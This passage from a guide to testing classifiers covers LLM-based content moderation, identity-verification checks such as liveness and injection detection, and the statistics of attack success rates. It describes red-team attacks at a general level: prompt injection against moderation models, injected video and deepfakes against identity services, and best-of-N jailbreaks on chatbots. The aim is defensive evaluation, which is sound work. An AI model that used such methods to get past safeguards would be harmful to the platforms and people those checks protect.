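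Other harmless speech is harder to test. When the researchers sorted the false positives by cause, counter-speech (replies that oppose hate) accounted for 6% to 9% of each service's total, dialect for 1% to 7% and reclaimed words for up to 10%. These are shares of the errors, so they depend on how many such posts the data contained. Reclaimed words caused none of Perspective's false positives in the sample, but this doesn't show that Perspective handles them well. To measure how well a classifier handles each kind of speech, a team needs a test set with a known number of harmless posts of that kind, preferably written by people who talk that way.

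A classifier that reads only the text cannot avoid some of these errors, even with more training examples. If a reclaimed word is affectionate from one speaker and abusive from another, the same sentence needs different labels under the policy, and the classifier will get one of them wrong. The platform can give the classifier more information or send such posts to reviewers who can see the conversation.

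Buyers who test only for missed abuse can also choose the wrong product. Zhu and colleagues altered harmless comments to make classifiers flag them, and tested existing systems on both these and altered toxic comments.

| System | Altered toxic comments missed | Altered harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.9% | 60.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama Guard | 77.2% | 3.5% |

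The systems rank in opposite orders in the first and second columns. Repairs can cause the same problem, since retraining one detector only on toxic comments raised its false positives on altered harmless comments from 56% to 75%. A sensible rule is to spend as much testing time on harmless cases as on harmful ones, and to report errors separately for each community so that a good average doesn't hide a group whose posts are repeatedly and wrongly removed.

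### When the policy is part of the input

A conventional classifier learns the policy from labelled examples, so a change in the rules has no effect until someone retrains it. Large language models can instead read the policy each time they judge a post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) writes the model's score as the probability of a violation given a combined input:

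p = P(violation | instruction, policy, content)

The policy is now one of the inputs, so editing it moves the model's decision boundary without changing the model. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) notes that a platform could reconfigure its moderation by changing one sentence, but argues that this approach isn't stable enough by itself. One reason it gives is prompt injection, in which a post contains text that the model mistakes for an instruction. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), even minor changes to a policy's wording can alter decisions about the same posts.

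Majumdar and colleagues tested how the level of detail in a policy affects what models flag. They collected 4,000 Bluesky posts. Two of the researchers labelled each post, and a third settled disagreements (κ = 0.813). The team then gave several models either short definitions of the forbidden content or fuller versions of the policy. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged, bringing it closer to the human rate. A platform that shortened its prompt to save money could therefore unintentionally roughly double its removals.

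Across versions of the policy, 95% to 96% of the models' decisions stayed the same, which the researchers describe as stable. But only 2.7% of a random sample of posts broke the rules. At that rate, a change in 4% to 5% of decisions could affect more posts than the total number that break the rules.

With the full policy, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. It caught about two-thirds of the violations, while Bluesky's system caught about one in eight. These figures depend on fewer than 30 violations among the 1,000 posts in the random sample. Nearly half of the posts Gemini flagged were harmless, or roughly 15 of every 1,000 posts it checked. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 17 million of the 1.14 billion Bluesky posts the researchers recorded in ten months. Bluesky's own system flagged no harmless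 posts in the sample.

None of the models that read the full policy flagged any of another 1,000 posts, which came from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. This suggests that the models rarely flag news reports, but it is a weak test for over-blocking because such accounts seldom use dialect or reclaimed words. The labels also have limits, because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow. The researchers used the rules of its outside supplier where they existed, and judged that 16.3% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were safe. Some of these labels may be mistakes, and others may follow a rule that outsiders can't see.

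Editing the policy can also have too little effect. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content, had an F1 of only 0.14 on the random posts, while the general model it was built from had 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full policy didn't close the gap, apparently because it kept applying the definition of harm it had learned in training.

Another approach is to show the model past decisions. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tests written policies and past decisions separately, and the system in *Case as Judge* relabels its stored cases when a policy changes. In the Bluesky study, past decisions worked about as well as written rules, with an F1 of 0.59 for Gemini, but made the open models more than six times slower. Using past decisions also gives testers something new to check, since one wrongly labelled decision could affect every post that resembles it.

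The platform should treat an edit to the policy as a new version of the classifier and test it before it goes live. Suppose a platform has 400 cases with settled labels and changes "remove insults" to "remove insults aimed at private individuals". A policy specialist marks 12 cases, all insults to politicians, whose label should change. The team runs all 400 again, and the model changes its decision on 31, including 10 of the 12. The edit missed two of the intended changes and caused 21 unintended ones. The team should also test a reworded version of the rule with the same meaning. If that changes 20 decisions as well, the problem is the model's sensitivity to wording, and rewriting the rule again is unlikely to fix it.

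## Testing identity verification

An identity service usually depends on several classifiers. Someone opening a bank account on a phone typically photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. The service then checks whether the document is genuine, whether the face in the selfie matches the photograph on the document, whether a live person is in front of the camera, and whether the images came from a real camera.

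The third check looks for presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a fake, such as a print, a screen or a mask. Vendors often call this check liveness detection. The fourth looks for injection attacks, which bypass the camera by feeding false images into the data stream. Vendors tend to publish results for one check at a time, but a bank needs to know how the four work together.

### Which check can stop which attack

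An honest applicant has to pass all four checks. An attacker has to fool only the ones that can detect the attack.

| Attack | Checks that can detect it |
|---|---|
| Forged document with the impostor's own photograph | Document check |
| Genuine document of someone who looks similar | Face match |
| Genuine document, with a mask or screen showing the owner's face | Liveness detection, and the face match if the likeness is poor |
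| Genuine document, with a false video fed into the data stream | Injection detection, sometimes liveness detection or the face match |

In the first attack, the impostor is a live person using a real camera and matches the photograph, so three of the four checks cannot detect the fraud.

Suppose a service's document check accepts 95% of genuine documents and 10% of forged ones. Its face match accepts 98% of honest applicants, its liveness check 95% and its injection check 99%. If the errors are independent, 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 88%, of honest applicants get through. The service rejects one in eight of them, although no single check rejects more than one in 20. An impostor with a forged document succeeds 0.10 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 9%, of the time, and a better face matcher would not lower that rate. Real errors are often linked, for example when a dim room spoils both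 photographs, so these figures are only rough.

SAIC, a contractor whose laboratory tests identity systems for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), describes a DHS evaluation of 3,024 combinations of document check, face match and liveness detection in *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026). The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and convenience. Errors can add up across checks: three checks that each accepted 77% of genuine users would together accept about 46%.

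Many of those combinations probably aren't on the market, so 46% isn't what a typical customer experiences. In another US government study that SAIC cites, the median acceptance rate across five systems was 85%. SAIC sells testing, so it has a reason to stress bad results, but the multiplication would be a problem regardless of who reported it.

### What the error rates count

Two rates describe a liveness check. APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) is the share of presentation attacks that it accepts as genuine, and BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks:

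APCER = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks of that type

BPCER = genuine presentations rejected as attacks / all genuine presentations

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is calculated separately for each type of attack, because an overall rate can hide a weakness. Suppose testers show a system 300 printed photos and 30 masks, and it accepts none of the photos and 15 of the masks. It has accepted 4.5% of all the attacks, but its APCER for masks is 50%, and an impostor who learns this will use a mask.

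A third rate, IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate), is the share of attacks that both pass the liveness check and match the victim's face. If ten masks out of 100 fool the liveness check and four of those ten also match, APCER is 10% and IAPAR is 4%. A buyer who compares one vendor's APCER with another's IAPAR will therefore tend to favour the second vendor.

For documents, the equivalents are the document false acceptance rate (DFAR), the share of fraudulent documents accepted, and the document false rejection rate (DFRR), the share of genuine ones rejected. Definitions vary, and the choice can make a product look better than it is. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) counts only documents that the system could process. Suppose 1,000 people photograph genuine licences, and the system can't process 200 of them and rejects 40 of the rest. Its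 DFRR is 40/800, or 5%, although 24% of the applicants failed the check. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies identity products, instead defines both rates as shares of transactions. A buyer should ask how many people started and how many finished, because those figures don't depend on the definition.

### Stored images, volunteers and real applicants

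*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways researchers test identity verification systems. A technology test runs the software on a fixed collection of stored samples. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but the collection may not resemble what applicants send, and if it is public, vendors may have trained their products on it. A scenario test has people use the system in a simulation of real conditions, which produces new images. An operational test takes place where the system is in use. Scenario and operational tests cost more and are harder to repeat exactly.

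A red team needs all three kinds of test. Stored images suit searches that compare successive versions of a model. A scenario test can include attackers who adapt. An operational test shows whether the product runs with the settings tested in the laboratory.

Injection detection is hard to test with stored images, because feeding them into a system is itself a kind of injection. Stored images can test whether the software recognises a manipulated picture, but testers need actual phones and browsers to check whether the app detects that no real camera was involved.

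### What the standards cover

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing presentation attack detection and reporting the results. It doesn't cover injection attacks, and it specifies how to measure error rates but not how low they should be. A buyer who is told that a product was "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" therefore still needs to see which attacks the laboratory used, how many, and what the error rates were.

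In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published a technical specification on injection attacks, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099). It doesn't cover how well a product implements cryptographic protections such as secure elements (tamper-resistant chips), or injected images that a system rejects for poor quality, though a buyer might expect it to cover both. A product can pass the evaluation and still have a flaw in how it protects data on its way to the server, which an ordinary security test would have to find.

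An international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in mid-2026. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication date. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists guidance on creating a test plan among its contents, and Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that the standard will probably weight attacks by complexity. This would help buyers, who can't easily tell at present whether a product stopped difficult attacks or only crude ones. Meanwhile, the laboratory iBeta tests products against the European specification.

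An impostor can use a deepfake in a presentation attack, by showing the generated face to the camera on a screen, or in an injection attack, by feeding it into the data stream. ISO has approved work on a separate standard for testing deepfake detection, ISO/IEC 26655. ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection* lists the standard's aims as comparability, repeatability and transparency. Until the standard exists, a vendor's claim to detect some percentage of deepfakes has no agreed meaning, and a buyer should at least ask whether the deepfakes were shown to the camera or injected.

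### What the American guideline requires

The guideline by Temoshok and colleagues, known as SP 800-63A-4, appeared in July 2025. It guides US federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them, and other organisations can adopt it voluntarily. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, the chapter with the rules, sets these limits:

| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Document | DFAR and DFRR of at most 10% each |
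| Face match | At most one false match in 10,000 and one false non-match in 100 |
| Presentation attacks | IAPAR below 7% |
| Injection attacks | None |

A face-matching system makes a false match when it accepts pictures of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when it rejects two pictures of the same person. Its error rates for any demographic group may be at most 25% higher than its overall rates. For example, if it wrongly rejects 0.6% of all applicants, it may wrongly reject at most 0.75% of any one group.

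The limit for forged documents is loose. If a system accepts 10% of forgeries and the attempts are independent, seven tries give an impostor a better than even chance of getting one accepted. Repeated tries with one forgery aren't independent, because it has the same faults each time, but someone who can buy several forgeries gets several independent tries. The guideline also requires other fraud controls, which may stop repeat attempts.

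The chapter sets no limit on BPCER, so a service could meet every figure in the table even if its liveness check rejected a third of honest applicants. Other rules do require the service to assess such difficulties and offer redress.

To detect injection attacks, services must use technical controls that look for signs of a false camera, and must analyse submitted images for manipulation. They must test the analysis software on available forgeries, record which kinds they used and how many the software missed, and give agencies these records on request. A bank can ask for the same records, but the guideline doesn't require services to provide them. The guideline sets no limit for injection detection, probably in part because nobody has yet agreed on how to measure it.

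Independent testing is mandatory for face matching and attack detection, but only recommended for document checks. The chapter also recommends periodic independent tests of fraud controls, such as red-teaming. Where staff compare faces by eye, NIST requires services to train them and test them every year, with training designed around attacks such as impersonation by twins or similar-looking relatives. The requirement is sensible given the earlier finding that passport officers with long experience did no better than students.

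### The 2025 Rally

DHS ran the largest recent public comparison, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, at a test facility in Maryland. It tested document checks, face matching and liveness detection in separate tracks, with a minimum "threshold" and a stricter "goal" for each measure. DHS published the results under aliases, so individual products are known only where vendors chose to identify themselves, and most of those vendors did well.

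In the document track, seven systems had to tell genuine documents from forgeries. The forgeries came through a collaboration with a laboratory of Homeland Security Investigations, the department's investigative arm. ICE's *Forty Years of Forensically Speaking* describes the laboratory's library of more than 332,000 genuine, counterfeit and altered documents and related reference materials. Access to such a collection is probably the best thing document examiners can bring to a test, since few engineers have handled a good forgery. But the Rally included no amateur forgeries, so its results can't show how much harder the laboratory's were to detect.

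Five of the seven systems missed the threshold for false acceptance, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Microblink (2026), one of the vendors, puts that threshold at 10%, the same as the federal limit. Its own system did best, accepting 0.88% of forgeries and rejecting 3.15% of genuine documents.

Another system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of forged ones. It was therefore more than three times as likely to accept a forged document as a genuine one, although its high overall rejection rate might have made it look secure.

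Published accounts differ on which documents DHS used. Biometric Update mentions identity documents from Maryland and California, while Microblink describes more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington DC. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) gives 24 states, perhaps by counting Washington as one. Neither Biometric Update nor Microblink explains the discrepancy, which matters because each state designs its own licences, and a result based on two designs would be weak evidence about the rest.

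Accounts of individual results can conflict too. Incode, another vendor, writes that its system met the programme's goals for identifying fraudulent documents. But Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Incode's system accepted 13.79% of the forgeries and missed even the threshold. The system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents.

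Of the 18 systems in the liveness track, 12 were passive and 6 were active. Passive systems analyse an image or video without requiring the applicant to do anything, while active systems require an action such as a head movement. Paravision (2026), a vendor that took part, reports 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack, from cheap prints and screens to costly specialised methods.

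Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the twelve passive systems, Paravision's, met the threshold for attacks, with an APCER of 1.7%. Paravision says the next-best passive system's error rate was eight times higher, which would be about 14%. However, eight of the twelve met the threshold for BPCER, the rate at which genuine users are rejected, so a bank that judged these products by how few customers complained would have been satisfied with most of them.

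One active system stopped every attack but rejected 6% of genuine users, just above the 5% limit. Another met every threshold, accepting 3.3% of attacks (APCER) and rejecting 4.8% of genuine users (BPCER), but took an average of 23 seconds. Paravision's passive system needed 2.3 seconds. Asking people to move takes time and doesn't guarantee better security.

Face matching went much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers took part in this track. Ten of the 16 systems met all the thresholds, and five met the goals. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that, on the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. Only seven systems had acceptable error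 rates in that comparison.

The higher rate applies to the lookalike attack described earlier. Suppose a system only just meets the federal limit of one false match in 10,000. At 11 times that rate, it would accept about one similar impostor in 900. Someone with 100 documents stolen from people similar to them would have roughly a 10% chance that at least one document worked, and a better chance after picking the closest likenesses. The Rally compared people with similar recorded details, who did not necessarily look alike, so a red team could add siblings and other real lookalikes.

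Together, the tracks show how little a pass on one check means. One document system, two liveness systems and ten face-matching systems met every threshold in their tracks. A buyer could combine the entrants in 7 × 18 × 16, or 2,016, ways, and only 1 × 2 × 10, or 20, of those combinations would have passed all three tracks. That is just under 1%, close to what SAIC reported for the department's own combinations. Even those 20 would not have faced injection attacks, which the trade press does not mention in any of the three tracks. (Incode's account does mention them.)

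### When the lights go down

Howard and colleagues measured how much the liveness figures above depend on the conditions in which people took their pictures. In September 2024 they had 634 paid volunteers take selfies on three models of phone, then ran the images through nine commercial passive liveness systems. The vendors had configured the systems to reject 1% of genuine people. The researchers set a limit of 3% and judged each system by its result on the phone on which it performed worst.

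| Conditions | Light | Who guided the volunteer | Systems within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light | 600–650 lux | Staff | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Automatic capture | 600–650 lux | The app | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Low light | 0–20 lux | Staff | 1 of 9 (11%) |

One system rejected almost nobody in office light. In low light, it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone 14 but only 4% of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22. The choice of phone mattered almost as much as the choice of vendor. In a statistical model covering all nine systems, low light roughly quadrupled the estimated odds of rejection, and automatic capture roughly doubled them. A typical system that rejected 1.4% of people in office light would reject 5.4% in low light.

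The automatic capture result is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. Staff no longer checked the pictures, the app cropped the faces differently, and the light was warmer and came more from the front. But this condition is the closest to how people really apply, so it is the best guide to what a customer will experience.

This experiment contained no attacks, so every error was an honest person wrongly rejected. A system that accepted every mask would have received a perfect score. The study therefore can't show how well the one system that stayed within the limit in all three conditions stops impostors.

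Poor lighting may also weaken security indirectly. Howard and colleagues argue that a service whose honest customers fail in dim light will be under pressure to loosen its threshold, which lets more attacks through in good light as well. They didn't measure this effect. It would fit the Rally's results, in which most passive systems worked well for genuine users but also let many attacks through, though those results could also reflect ordinary weakness at detecting attacks. A team can find out by running attacks and honest volunteers through the same version of a system, at the same threshold, in both bright and dim rooms.

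### Injection, and a test that a vendor paid for

Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* summarises a talk by Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories, who considers injection the industry's main fear in 2026. Injection is slightly harder to start than a presentation attack, but easy to repeat on a large scale. Online communities, including one with 45,000 users, share advice on it. Attackers also inject forged images of documents, so injection threatens the initial document check as well as the selfie. He thinks software can still detect most generated documents, though they have improved dramatically in a couple of years.

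Allgrove also called presentation attack detection fairly mature and effective. This seems too generous, at least for the average product, because eleven of twelve passive systems missed the Rally's threshold for attacks. He argues more convincingly that a test of injection detection provides less assurance as attackers' tools change, so services have to repeat it. The argument is sound, although his laboratory would benefit from the extra work.

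NIST explains that liveness detection gives some protection against injected video, because the attacker still has to produce a false video that the liveness check accepts. But software that looks for the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen won't find either in a video that was never shown to the camera.

In 2026 Incode published the results of a test by SocialProof Security, a firm run by the security specialist Rachel Tobac. Biometric Update's *Incode mobile identity verification posts zero bypasses in adversarial testing* reports that Tobac made more than 110 attempts of 13 types, including injected video, deepfakes, replays and manipulated documents. The aim was to imitate a "moderately capable external attacker". No attack got through Incode's mobile app. On the web, deepfakes had mixed results, and injection succeeded repeatedly until Incode fixed the problem. Tobac then tested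 again and found no way through.

The test is more useful than most vendors' publications because it included attacks on complete flows and disclosed a failure. The difference between app and browser is believable. A phone's operating system lets an app check that the device and its camera are genuine, while a browser gives the user more control over the video source. A bank that accepts applications through both should test both, since an impostor can choose the weaker one. Phones are still vulnerable, and Allgrove says most injection attacks target Android devices.

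The clean results are weaker evidence than they look. If the 110 attempts were spread evenly, each attack type was tried only eight or nine times. A document check that accepted 13.79% of forgeries, as Incode's did in the Rally, would still stop eight in a row about three times in ten. In the second round, Tobac was testing repairs made in response to her own attacks, so a different tester might still have gotten past them. Biometric Update's account gives no figure for honest users rejected before or after the repairs. Incode chose the tester, presumably paid her, and decided to publish the results, though a company trying only to look good could have left out the web results.

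### A test of the whole chain

The Rally tested single checks with hundreds of volunteers, and Tobac tested whole flows with about a hundred attempts. A bank choosing a service can borrow from both. It can run each class of attack through the complete service, on the phones and browsers its customers use, and have every check record its verdict even when another check has already rejected the application. These figures are invented:

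| Attack, 40 attempts each | Document check objects | Face match objects | Liveness check objects | Injection check objects | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged document, own face | 34 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Genuine document, similar face | 2 | 37 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Genuine document, mask or screen | 1 | 12 | 36 | 0 | 1 |
| Genuine document, injected video | 1 | 6 | 15 | 28 | 6 |

In the first row, six forgeries passed the document check, but the service accepted only five because another check rejected the sixth. That rejection was a false alarm, since the impostor's face was real and matched the photograph. The same forgery would probably succeed on a second try, so the bank should count six weaknesses instead of five.

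In the last row, twelve injected videos got past the injection check, and the liveness check or the face match stopped six of them for good reasons. If the vendor later loosens the liveness check for customers in dim rooms, some of these attacks will start to work, even though the injection check is unchanged. A report that listed only the final decisions would not have shown this risk.

The same service also has to process a few hundred honest volunteers at the same settings. They should vary in age and skin tone, and use old and new phones in good and bad light. Without this test, the vendor could do well on all four rows by rejecting almost everybody.

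A document examiner should choose the forgeries, because a team that makes its own will tend to produce faults it already knows how to look for. The law restricts the possession of false documents, so the bank will usually have to hire a laboratory permitted to keep them. If the service accepts 40 types of document and the budget covers forgeries of five, the examiner should pick the five that criminals currently forge most.

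## Measuring the result and saying how sure it is

In the example above, the identity service accepted one of 40 attacks with a mask or screen, a success rate of 2.5%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 13%. A buyer would also need to know how many honest applicants the service rejected, how much the attack cost and whether anyone tried a better mask.

### What belongs beside the success rate

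An attack success rate needs a clear denominator. Suppose testers make five payments with each of 20 stolen cards, and the bank approves 12 payments on four cards. The success rate is 12% of payments or 20% of cards. A thief pays for each card, so the 20% figure is the one to compare with the price of a card.

One attack can look far better than another because it had more tries at each request. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues examined a claim by Huang and colleagues that their attack on the chatbot Llama 2 succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for an older attack. The new attack took the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the older one got a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent requests with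 no special attack to a smaller version of Llama 2, 83% succeeded within 50 tries. A red team should report how often simple repetition succeeds, so that readers can see how much its other methods add.

Mistakes in judging the results can also distort the rate. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = (share of real successes recognised) × α + (share of failures miscounted as successes) × (1 − α)

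Suppose 2% of altered threats get past a moderation classifier and are still threats. A judge who recognises 90% of these but also counts 5% of the other attempts as successes will report a 6.7% success rate, more than three times the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system, because a judge whose error rates differ between two equally safe systems will make one look worse.

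The report should give the false-positive rate at the same threshold as the success rate. These figures are invented:

| Threshold for blocking | Attacks approved | Honest payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60 of 500 (12%) | 50 of 10,000 (0.5%) |
| 0.50 | 15 of 500 (3%) | 400 of 10,000 (4%) |
| 0 | 0 of 500 (0%) | 10,000 of 10,000 (100%) |

At a threshold of 0, the bank blocks every payment and gets a perfect score on the attack test. A vendor could also test attacks at a threshold of 0.50 and legitimate payments at 0.80, then truthfully report that 3% of attacks got through and 0.5% of legitimate payments were blocked, although no single threshold achieves both rates.

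The report should also list the confirmed failures by severity, the kinds of attack the testers tried, and the time and money they spent before finding the first failure.

### What zero successes can show

ADVANCE.AI's *The Next Frontier of Identity Fraud* (2026) reports that the laboratory BixeLab made 600 injection attacks on the company's liveness software, using ten types of payload such as face swaps and deepfake videos, and that none succeeded. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

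(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 600 attempts, this gives an upper bound of 0.5%. If the true rate were any higher, a run of 600 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of attempts, which also gives 0.5%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of treatments, recommends the rule only for samples above 30. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, a team can replace 0.05 with 0.01, which raises the bound to 0.76%.

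The bound is not an estimate. It doesn't mean that one injection in 200 will succeed, only that the test can't rule this out.

Teams can also use the formula to plan a test. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, they need 299 independent attempts if 1% of attacks work, and about 3,000 if 0.1% do.

The usual error bars, r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the measured rate and n is the number of observations, can't show the uncertainty in a result of zero because their width is zero when r is 0. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which error bars of this kind, meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time, did so only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 observations. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which common statistical software can calculate. The range of 6% to 27% given earlier for a bank's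 live system, which accepted six of 44 altered frauds, is a Wilson interval. The usual formula would have given 3.5% to 24%.

### When 600 attempts are really ten

ADVANCE.AI's 600 attempts were probably not independent. If the software recognises one face-swap video, it will probably recognise the next one made with the same tool. In the extreme case, all the attempts with each type of payload succeed or fail together. The test then contains only ten observations, one for each type, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

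Attempts of the same type are probably somewhere between independent and certain to have the same outcome. Statisticians measure this with an intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the attempts are independent and 1 when they all have the same outcome. The table's figures are for 60 attempts with each payload and come from a beta-binomial model, in which each type has its own success rate.

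| Correlation within a type (ρ) | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 26% |

The test can't show which row is right, because all 600 attempts ended the same way and so don't show how much the types differ. The vendor should publish both extremes, or at least the number of types beside the number of attempts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting both counts for language-model tests. In one reading test, accounting for the fact that several questions shared a passage made the error bars three times as wide.

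Even the 26% applies only to types of payload like the ten tested, and an attacker with a different type may do much better. An attacker can also choose whichever of the ten is most likely to succeed. With 60 attempts per type, the bound for any single type would be 4.9% even if the attempts were independent.

BixeLab described the result more cautiously than its client did. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* reports that the laboratory found no successful bypass "within the scope of executed testing". The laboratory also noted that the evaluation was not accredited, because the American accreditation programme doesn't yet cover this kind of test.

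Other vendors also report that no attacks succeeded. ID Tech Wire (2026) describes a BixeLab test of Aware's software in which all 600 injection attacks, of ten types, failed, and Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud* describes another test with no successful attacks. A buyer can't rank these products by their attack scores, so the false-positive rate matters more. ADVANCE.AI's announcement doesn't include one, while Aware and Oz Forensics both report 0%. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* claims no successful injections in 40 days of testing and a 1.3% false rejection rate. iProov's 1.3% is not necessarily worse than the others' 0%, because a small test can easily miss errors.

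For example, BixeLab's test of a different product against masks and similar attacks included 40 genuine presentations by eight people. Even if the software had accepted all 40, the upper bound on its false rejection rate would be 7%. If it tends to give the same person the same result each time, there are in effect only eight observations, and the bound is 31%.

### What repeated tries do

Attackers rarely stop after one failure. With a success rate of p per independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

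1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The best passive liveness system in the 2025 Rally accepted 1.7% of attacks. If attempts are independent, an impostor who tries 40 times has about an even chance of getting through. But the rate could also be 1.7% because 17 masks in 1,000 always work and the rest never do, in which case retrying with the same mask wouldn't help.

| Attempts with the same mask | Every attempt has a 1.7% chance | 1.7% of masks always work |
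|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| 40 | 50% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 82% | 1.7% |

In the second case, as with forged documents, only new masks help, and trying 40 different ones would again give about an even chance. A team can test which case fits better by trying each of 50 masks ten times and checking whether the successes come from a few masks or are spread among many.

Most systems are probably somewhere in between, so a ranking based on single attempts may not hold for repeated ones. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on the language model GPT-4.1-mini. The one that succeeded less often on the first try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. Their method uses n tries at each harmful request to predict the result of N tries:

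share still resisting after N tries = (share still resisting after n tries) × (n/N)^a

The exponent a describes how quickly the share of requests that still fail shrinks with more tries, and the researchers estimate it from the same n tries. If 40% of requests still fail after 100 tries and a is 0.3, about 20% will still fail after 1,000. Using 100 tries, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The method assumes that a failed try doesn't affect later ones, which is reasonable for a chatbot that starts afresh each time. The assumption fails if a bank blocks a card after a suspicious payment, which makes later tries less likely to succeed, or if an attacker learns from each failure, which makes them more likely to succeed.

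A limit on attempts can therefore help a lot, depending on what it applies to. Five tries per account would cut the impostor's chance from 50% to 8% if the tries are independent. But an impostor who can open eight accounts has 40 tries again, so the service should also limit tries per device and per document, which are harder to replace. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2020) includes a 2017 revision note that limits attempts to five.

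Limits on attempts also affect honest applicants, whose failures often share a cause. If a dim room causes the first rejection, the next four attempts in the same room will probably fail too. The team should measure how many honest applicants run out of attempts, since the rejection rate for single attempts doesn't show this.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of attempts before the test and reporting success both per attempt and cumulatively. Otherwise, a team can stop after whatever number of attempts supports its argument.

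### Would these testers have found a weakness?

The formulas for independent attempts don't apply when the tester learns from each result. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who makes a hundred tries, adapting each one to the last, has run one trial. If five testers each search separately for a week and find nothing, the sample size is five, and a sixth tester of similar ability could still have as much as a 45% chance of succeeding.

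A single trial by a good expert team can still be strong evidence. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. Its failure to break a system multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. If a second team breaks 90% of weak systems but also 85% of strong ones, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. The success rate against weak systems therefore doesn't show by itself how strong the evidence from a failed attack is. Kaur invented these percentages to illustrate the reasoning, and real teams rarely know theirs.

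A bank can roughly estimate what share of weaknesses its testers miss by secretly planting known ones in a copy of its system. If the testers find only one of five, then finding nothing in the real system is weak evidence that it is secure. The estimate may be wrong if the person who plants the weaknesses chooses ones that are unusually easy or hard to find.

### Why the success rate isn't the rate of abuse

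A red team chooses its attacks because they might work, while real attackers use whatever they know. The production rate depends on how common each kind of attack is:

share of real fraud missed = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here w is each kind's share of real attempts and s is its success rate. In this invented example, fraudsters discover a new method between spring and autumn:

| Kind of attack | Approved in the red-team test | Share of real fraud, spring | Share of real fraud, autumn |
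|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stolen-card order | 5 of 100 (5%) | 94% | 65% |
| Amount kept just low enough | 40 of 200 (20%) | 5% | 5% |
| Early-morning order | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1% | 30% |

The red team got 165 of its 500 payments approved, or 33%. The bank missed about 6% of real fraud in spring and 22% in autumn, although the classifier was the same all year. The 33% depends on how the team divided its attempts, and would have been much higher if the team had placed 400 early-morning orders.

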